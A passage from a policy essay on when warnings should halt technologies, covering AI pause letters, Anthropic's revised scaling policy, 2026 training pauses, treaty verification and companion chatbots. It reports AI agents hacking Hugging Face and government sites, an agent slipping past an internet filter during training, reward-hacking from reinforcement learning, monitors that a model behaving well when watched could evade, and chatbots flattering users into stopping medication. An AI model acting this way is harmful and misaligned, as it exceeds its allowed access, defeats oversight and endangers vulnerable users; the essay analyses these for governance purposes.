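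But marketing can't explain everything. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to sell then. Companies have also disclosed embarrassing failures and accepted some setbacks. OpenAI let METR describe its agents' attack in detail, although Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the FBI, and Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*.

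Conflicts of interest also affect people who deny the danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had good reason to oppose restrictions. It makes more sense to listen to people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a major computing prize with LeCun for the same line of work, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He later put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

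Hinton is almost certainly sincere, but he can still be wrong. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Most of the company heads are probably sincere too. But Kate Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell when she decided it was too dangerous, while the companies are still building AI. Their continuing doesn't prove they are lying, since they may think careful developers should get there first, but it does mean they don't consider the harm so plain that nobody could justify the risk.

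### Which AI is plainly harmful?

Many of AI's benefits are better established than its worst dangers. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than the standard method and left radiologists with 44 per cent fewer scans to read. In a study of about 5,000 customer-service workers, an AI assistant increased the number of problems solved per hour by around 15 per cent and helped beginners most.

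None of these benefits required a superintelligence, so people could keep all of them without building one, just as chemists can make mirror-image medicines without mirror bacteria. People would give up whatever a superintelligence might add, such as cures that human researchers have failed to find. These gains could be immense, but they are at least as speculative as the disaster, because a superintelligence would deliver them only if it did what people wanted.

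The kinds of AI therefore need separate verdicts.

| Kind of AI | Route to harm | How plain is the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Apps for making fake nudes | Design | Plain |
| Agents skilled at hacking, with internet access and weak supervision | Accident | Plain, though the damage so far has been limited |
| Models that advise novices on making viruses | Misuse | Disputed |
| Agents much more capable than today's, working with little oversight | Loss of control | Disputed |
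| Superintelligence built with today's methods | Loss of control | A serious danger is disputed, and certain extinction is speculative |

The harm from poorly supervised hacking agents is plain because researchers have seen how it happens more than once, with models from more than one company. It is also avoidable without giving up the models. Whether AI can help a novice make a dangerous virus is a factual dispute that a larger trial with current models could do much to settle.

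The danger of superintelligence is harder to judge because nobody can safely build one to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that everyone would die, and they are much more confident than their evidence justifies. But the early steps in the disaster they describe look real, because developers don't fully understand their models and can't always control how they behave. It is therefore reasonable to ask developers how they would keep control of a superintelligence. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling one, and no company has since published a solution that other researchers generally accept.

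## Restraint in AI development so far

People who want to slow AI down often cite the biologists who paused their own research. When critics of a proposed halt asked for a precedent, the Future of Life Institute pointed to the biologists' conference at Asilomar. AI companies have since paused some of their work, but mostly for weeks and usually after something had gone wrong.

### Two public appeals

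OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause by every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

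No leading company paused. In May Google said it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter, but he had founded his own AI company, xAI, that March. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Even the letter's organiser expected it to fail, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a negotiated pause could work. The request was also harder to grant than Paul Berg's had been. Biologists in 1974 depended on a few public funders and had little money at stake, whereas AI companies had investors to satisfy and no way to check what their rivals were doing. The institute responded to the worry about rivals by arguing that nobody could catch up in six months. But six months was probably also too short to solve the safety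 problems, and the institute itself expected that work to take longer.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a different demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates. The statement's site lists 71,390 signatures, while another of the institute's pages lists 134,015.

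This demand is easier to support than the one in 2023, because it doesn't restrict existing AI and forbids only something that nobody has built. But its conditions are vaguer. The signatories don't say who would decide that scientists agree, or how large a dissenting minority could be. Supporters also describe the demand differently. Tegmark says experts want to "ban" superintelligence, but Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who also signed, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, though that requirement would amount to a ban if nobody could ever meet it.

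### Promises to stop at a stated danger level

AI companies have mostly preferred conditional commitments. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and lists the safeguards it must have in place before going further. If a model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, the company promises to stop until they are.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was the first of these. Under one of its thresholds, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger filters on what users could ask and better protection against theft. In the original promise, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

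Conditional commitments are appealing because people can accept them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is now. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary expects never to reach the threshold, so the promise seems to require no sacrifice. The Asilomar scientists overcame their disagreement in a similar way, by matching precautions to levels of risk.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish a long laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Its promise therefore led to better safeguards but never to a pause.

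### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The new version argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

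Anthropic's two other stated reasons were that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped and that it couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Under the February version, Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could speed up AI research dramatically. It will delay if it has a clear lead over everyone else, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic can't yet match them.

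The second of these promises is weaker than it may look, because a single careless competitor cancels it. If four competitors each had an independent 70 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 24 per cent of the time. Even if they all did, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it, which companies rarely give each other.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely instead on arguments that it judges reasonable. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger because it would have cost Anthropic a great deal. If Anthropic instead admitted in a published report that the risk was too high and then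 released the model anyway, the effect would be much smaller.

On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to see the change fairly favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would break. Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally, but it still largely assesses its own work.

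Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic feared that it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. Anthropic says this situation hasn't happened yet, which means it withdrew the pledge before anyone could find out whether it would keep it.

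### The pauses of 2026

Five months later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

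OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next flagship model, Astra. It waited longer before starting its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such training can teach a model to cheat to earn the reward, and both OpenAI and Anthropic partly blamed it for their agents' behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). In a post about Astra, OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August, once the run met new safety and security requirements.

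Astra had played no part in the attack. But on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its own conditional policy, and slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had made such a commitment over hacking before. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release with the most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. The policy led to a delay and tighter controls, but nobody at OpenAI proposed leaving Astra unbuilt.

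On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during three tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, described Anthropic as the company that insisted it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed changes the company had made since the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended both outside hacking tests of unreleased models and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. For weeks, therefore, outsiders had no reliable way to tell which companies had paused.

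OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, until it was confident that it had enough additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

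| Company | What it stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | Two weeks | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning runs | Until 28 August | Restarted under new requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly resumed, with some still paused on 31 August |
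| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September | To resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI delayed its most important product even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would give up a dangerous technology, because both companies stopped to repair their test environments and monitoring and meant to continue afterwards.

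Both companies have since tried to make stopping more routine. Under OpenAI's new system, monitoring tools alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic has built a similar system. Such tools can catch an agent in the middle of an attack if they recognise it, but they would be less useful against a model that behaved well whenever it detected monitoring.

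### Why developers abandon AI systems

Far more AI projects end without any public announcement. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why AI projects are abandoned. They searched the responses recorded in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". After they removed cases in which the developer had only changed the system or had later brought it back, 91 remained. They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned.

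The table shows how many cases involved each reason. A case can have several reasons, and a range means the paper gives two slightly different counts.

| Reason | 91 cases from the database | 12 abandoned projects in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Criticism from the public, experts, users or staff | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal worries | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems | 23–26 | 11 |
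| Priorities or disagreements inside the organisation | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 6 |

The two groups differ mainly because of how Chappidi and Singh found them. People add a system to the database because it has caused a controversy, and 85 per cent of the 91 systems were already in use when their developers abandoned them. Many of the projects in the survey were never put into use. They failed because, for instance, the team lacked good data, couldn't measure what it wanted to predict, or found that it would be cheaper to buy a similar product.

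The survey is too small to show how common each reason is, and the participants chose which projects to describe. But if the pattern is typical, ethical objections seldom stop an AI system before it exists. They usually succeed later, when objectors can point to victims or angry users. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also came after real damage. Warnings would then be unreliable protection against a system whose first serious failure left no chance to recover.

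Organisations often resume projects they have stopped. After one of its self-driving cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, Uber suspended the cars there but later ran them in Pittsburgh. Malta dropped a plan for video surveillance, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, several people expected their organisations to return to the abandoned project when they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations write down the conditions for restarting a project when they stop it. Few of the people they surveyed had any formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

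### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge was that one company's restraint achieves too little, which is also an argument for joint restraint. In a later analysis of its hacking incidents, Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development" and admits that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed how badly its models could behave. In an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies also called for a joint slowdown.

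Dario Amodei made the case at more length on 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

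The agreement among Amodei, Altman and Musk is less substantial than it sounds. Outside evaluators would help people find out what the companies are doing, which people couldn't do in August, but evaluators wouldn't slow development by themselves. None of the three men named a pace that his company would keep to.

The American government has been willing to discuss AI safety but not slowing AI development. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates that the companies are supposed to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can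 enforce it. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

His government had also agreed with China to hold regular talks and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries didn't agree to limit anything. But governments have to start talking before they can verify each other's promises. American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles.

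### Would a pause backfire?

Some critics think a slowdown would be a mistake even if governments could agree on one. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, who then studied the inner workings of language models at EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire whether it failed or succeeded.

Part of her argument is that safety researchers learn by working with capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study and spent much of their time on theory, most of which she thinks led nowhere. The later methods that made chatbots helpful and fairly harmless came from experiments. She expected a pause to make research unproductive again, with plausible but wrong ideas going uncorrected because nobody could test them.

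Like other opponents of a slowdown, she also expected progress to be more abrupt after a pause. If the computing power available for the largest models kept growing fourfold each year, the first model trained after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one trained before it. Developers would have had no intermediate models from which they might have learned to handle the jump.

Her remaining objection is about enforcement. If only some countries paused, the work would move to others that might be less careful. If every country had to pause, she thought enforcement would probably require a global government. In a discussion of her argument, she put the chance that this would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to control AI at only 1 or 2 per cent.

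On those numbers a pause is a bad idea, mainly because of the estimate of tyranny. If that estimate is right and tyranny would be about as bad as extinction, a pause would be a bad bet even for someone who put the risk from AI at 25 per cent. Critics replied that the estimate depends on what kind of enforcement people imagine. An ordinary treaty with inspections would be much less frightening than a world body with its own army. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, hasn't produced a world government. Belrose didn't rule out an ordinary treaty for AI, but she thought it unlikely to be enough.

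The critics reply that governments could avoid the sudden jump by raising limits in steps, with tests at each one. Governments could also use a pause to set up lasting rules. Belrose objected that governments might never agree on those rules, which would leave the world with the partial pause she thought would do harm. Neither side had much evidence about how likely agreement was, but the American government's position in 2026 supports her pessimism.

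Her point about learning from experiments has held up best. The incidents of 2026 exposed faults that neither theory nor the companies' own tests had revealed. But they showed that the training she had praised didn't stop capable agents from breaking into other people's computers. One reply to her in 2023 was that such training might only teach a model to play a nicer character, without changing what it would do in a new situation. A pause on larger models would also leave researchers with today's models to study, which they are far from understanding.

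### What a treaty would have to verify

Most published proposals for a treaty to prevent superintelligence would have inspectors monitor the large clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train frontier models. Inspectors couldn't look for a superintelligence itself, because the treaty would be meant to stop anyone from building one.

Such clusters are fairly easy to find. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images and power companies know about it. The chips are also hard to make in secret. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, produce nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said.

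The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would prohibit training that used more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, while letting people keep using existing AI. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a place that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so the time that 16 of them would need to reach the limit is

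10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. With 10,000 of them, it would take around three days. Someone with a few chips in a basement could therefore do little in secret, but a large data centre could break the rule over a weekend.

That is why inspectors would also have to know what the chips in a legal data centre were doing. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that each chip should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a small random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. If a forbidden project used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This works only for chips that inspectors know about, and only if nobody can tamper with the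 fingerprints.

Some problems with inspecting AI development are harder to solve. Companies and governments already own millions of advanced chips, and inspectors would have to track down enough of them to rule out a secret cluster. Part of training consists of having models attempt tasks over and over, which looks much like ordinary customer use. A government that let inspectors study its data centres closely would also worry about spies stealing its models, just as the United States worried about its laboratories when it rejected inspections for biological weapons.

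Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do what had once required about 1,000. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers, or stop people from finding better methods.

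The draft treaty takes the second course and would ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips without monitoring scientists' work, but to enforce a research ban they would have to watch what scientists study and publish. Belrose's fear of an oppressive system is much more plausible for this ban than for data centre monitoring.

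## Criteria for when a warning should stop a technology

A ban on research intrudes on far more people than a limit on chips, which is a good reason to forbid no more than is needed to prevent the harm. Most people who take warnings seriously would stop a few technologies, leave most alone, and speed up the ones that make the others safer.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could stop technology in general, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. Ideally, researchers would develop vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors well before anyone could easily make new biological weapons.

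Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that research funders and regulators apply the idea to whole groups of technologies. Their model is climate policy, where low-emission energy has reduced a danger by replacing its source. They want to advance substitutes like these, along with safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful, and defensive technologies, which protect people from it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, imagines that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, many of the people in the Americas who died of European diseases might have lived.

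This works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find only that both are "sometimes viable". Protective technologies can themselves be dangerous. Nielsen points out that brain-computer interfaces might help people against a hostile superintelligence but could create new opportunities for misuse.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more enthusiastic version in "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to build faster, but to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better air filters, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He also prefers technologies that don't give one government or company power over everyone else, so he would dislike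 the cameras and microphones that Bostrom imagined.

Defensive acceleration reduces the number of technologies that need to be stopped. For example, a pathogen is less dangerous if buildings already filter it out. But the number doesn't fall to zero, because some dangers may allow no defence and some tools help attackers as much as defenders.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone who wants to act early also has to decide with limited knowledge. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and jobs depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol, which oil refineries and car engines had come to depend on long before scientists could show what small doses of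 lead did to children.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose faults people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. This is sensible for most products, but it assumes that people will survive the fault. If the first clear evidence against mirror bacteria came from an outbreak, it would come too late to correct the mistake.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Lazar argues that people can say useful things about the future if they stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures they can understand from existing systems and institutions. He thinks they should look for particular features that make harm more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. His main example is software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Researchers showed early on that such software could discriminate against minorities, and the damage has so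 far been smaller than their work might have led people to fear. Lazar credits the researchers for this. He may be right, but it is hard to rule out that the danger was smaller than they thought.

Lazar also gives four conditions that make looking ahead especially worthwhile: progress is rapid, discoveries could reach the whole of society quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. He thinks AI meets all four, though he grants that the speed of deployment is contentious. These are reasons to investigate a technology early, and someone could accept all four without wanting to stop it.

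### One dial for all progress?

Selective restraint also faces a political objection. In "The Dial of Progress" (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen had answered warnings about AI with arguments that he found bizarrely poor. His theory was that they believe politics has, in effect, a single dial for all progress, so society can't require fewer permissions for houses and power stations while making AI harder to build. On this view, a campaign against one dangerous technology holds back everything else too, so even someone who accepts the danger has a reason to oppose the campaign.

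Mowshowitz found an example of this belief in the COVID-19 epidemic. In March 2020, the economist Robin Hanson had argued for letting small groups deliberately infect themselves and then isolate. Cowen replied that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent", so the proposal would in practice amount to letting the virus spread.

Mowshowitz thinks the idea of a single dial has a lot of truth in it but is too simple. During the epidemic, people who cared about details did eventually get somewhat saner rules on masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors. If there really were one dial, he would turn it up as far as it was likely to go, even though that might increase the risk from AI, because he thinks a more prosperous society would make better decisions. But he would much rather have a narrow exception for extinction risks. He proposes a trade in which people who worry about AI also campaign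 for faster progress in housing, energy and medicine, and their opponents stop using bad arguments to dismiss the danger.

One of his readers replied that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping the rest of technology. This is a good answer to the claim about all progress, because computers and mobile phones spread widely in the decades when American utilities ordered hardly any reactors.

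Caution about one line of research does spread to others in the same field, though. Objections to cooling the planet stopped a balloon flight that would have released nothing, and the American order against dangerous virus research held up work on tuberculosis. So warnings usually put harmless related research at the most risk. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria tried to limit this damage by keeping their request narrow.

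### Eight questions

The questions in the table are a way to decide which warnings deserve that kind of exception. A yes always favours stopping the technology.

| Question | What counts as yes |
|---|---|
| Is there a mechanism that doesn't depend on a story? | Critics can describe each step that leads to the harm, and other specialists can check at least some of the steps |
| Does the harm come from normal use? | It happens when people use the technology as its makers intend |
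| Is the harm irreversible? | Once it starts, people can't stop it or repair the damage |
| Would it stay hidden until wide use? | Small trials wouldn't reveal it, or the first failure would itself be the disaster |
| Can people get the benefits another way? | Something safer would do most of the same work |
| Are the capable builders few and checkable? | Inspectors, funders or suppliers could find nearly all of them |
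| Is delay cheap, for everyone who would bear it? | Nobody loses much that they couldn't get later |
| Would refusal change the outcome? | Others would stop too, or would take long enough for the delay to be useful |

Most of these criteria come from published frameworks. Gardiner and Steel, who defended narrower forms of precaution, wanted warnings to describe realistic outcomes and plausible mechanisms. The concern with irreversible harm appears in the Rio Declaration and in Arrow and Fisher's economic work. The question about hidden harm restates Collingridge's dilemma, and the Wingspread Statement called for considering alternatives.

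The question about builders draws on Scharre and Lamberth's study of weapons and Sandberg's comparison of a wide range of attempts to control technology. Sandberg found that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body decides and enforces. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because people could copy the code anywhere. It did better against online gambling after 2006, when it stopped banks and card companies from processing payments. Even so, Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

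The questions about normal use and refusal are a synthesis of the arguments over misuse and replaceability. The choice of these eight questions is also a synthesis, as is the part of the delay question about who bears the burden.

Each side would object to some of the eight questions. Jonas would act on a frightening forecast before anyone had worked out the mechanism, and he wouldn't weigh the harm of delay against the survival of humanity. Smith and Andreessen could complain that the question about a mechanism is too easy to pass, since a clever critic can make almost any series of steps sound plausible. Andreessen would add that the deaths of patients waiting for a cure deserve more weight than one question in eight. People who doubt that restraint achieves much will nearly always answer no to the last question, so the other seven will hardly matter to them.

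The criteria serve different purposes, so a warning shouldn't be judged by how many it meets. If there is no mechanism for the harm, there is nothing to weigh. If there is one, the size of the harm, whether people could undo it, and what would be lost by delaying determine how likely the harm must be before stopping is the better choice, as in the earlier formula for waiting. The number of builders and the effect of refusal determine whether anyone can stop the technology.

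For leaded petrol in 1925, the answer to all eight questions would have been yes. People already knew that lead was poisonous and that alcohol could replace it, and very few companies made the additive. For saccharin in 1977, fewer answers would have been yes. The evidence of cancer came from rats, and no other artificial sweetener was on sale in the United States, so a warning label was a reasonable compromise. These results are encouraging, but the questions are easier to answer well when the outcome is already known.

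### Six cases

The answers in this table are judgements, and several are debatable. IVF is judged as it looked in 1975, before any child had been born through it.

| Case | Mechanism | Normal use | Irreversible | Hidden | Benefits another way | Few builders | Cheap delay | Refusal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes, so far |
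| IVF in 1975 | Weak | Yes | For the child | No | Rarely | Yes | No | For some years |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | For some users | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | A little |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Not for threatened states | Little, alone |
| Superintelligence | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes, so far | Disputed | Mostly if joint |
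| "AI Torture Chamber" | Disputed | Yes, if models can suffer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A little |

Mirror life has the best case for a ban, even though it does not meet the criterion that normal use would cause harm. A mirror bacterium that stayed in its flask would hurt nobody. IVF has nearly the opposite pattern, because any harm would have come from normal use but would have shown early.

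The row for superintelligence contains the most disputes, partly because the question about a mechanism is unusually hard for critics of the technology to answer. Nielsen argues that if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence, so the description can't show what a superintelligence would add. He contrasts this with Szilard and Einstein, who could tell Roosevelt which material might explode and why. It would therefore be unfair to make critics describe every step, but if they didn't have to describe any, they could make the same claim about any machine they disliked. A reasonable compromise is to check the early steps, such as whether developers can control the systems they already have.

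### A fairly clear case: companion chatbots

Companies design companion chatbots to act like a friend or partner, and some people use general chatbots in the same way. Critics can explain the harm without relying on fiction. A company gains when people keep talking to its chatbot, and people tend to keep talking to a chatbot that agrees with them. Such agreement is dangerous when the user is a lonely child or is losing touch with reality.

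In one reported case collected by Psychiatric Times (2025), a chatbot agreed with its user that the government was watching him. In another, ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. Such reports show that the harm can happen but not how often. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, summarised in Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe*, gives a better idea of how common it is. Most people don't form emotional relationships with ChatGPT, but for a minority, heavy use was associated with loneliness, less contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may use it more.

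Most people who become attached to a chatbot can recover by no longer using it, though some have died. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company agreed to settle in January 2026.

The history of GPT-4o is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma. When OpenAI released the model in May 2024, the campaign group Public Citizen urged the company to suspend its flirtatious voice mode because of the risk to vulnerable users. Few people depended on the model then. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

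The other answers count against a ban. Some users benefit. In experiments by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, at least for a while. Free models are also widely available, so almost any small company can build a companion. Platformer reported on founders who decided their own bot was unsafe and shut it down. They were right to shut it down if it was hurting people, but anyone who wanted a similar bot could find one elsewhere.

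Changing the product makes more sense. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which shows that a company can remove a risky use without closing. Lawsuits give other companies a reason to do the same. *Red-Teaming GenAI Chatbots* (2026) lists lawsuits against Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta that treat flattery, deception and human-like design as product faults. Liability is appropriate for this kind of harm because there is an identifiable victim and a company that can pay. However, money can't compensate a dead child, so age limits are also justified. Some adults will still choose a companion chatbot that is bad for them, and people disagree about how far the law should protect them.

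### A contested case: the "AI Torture Chamber"

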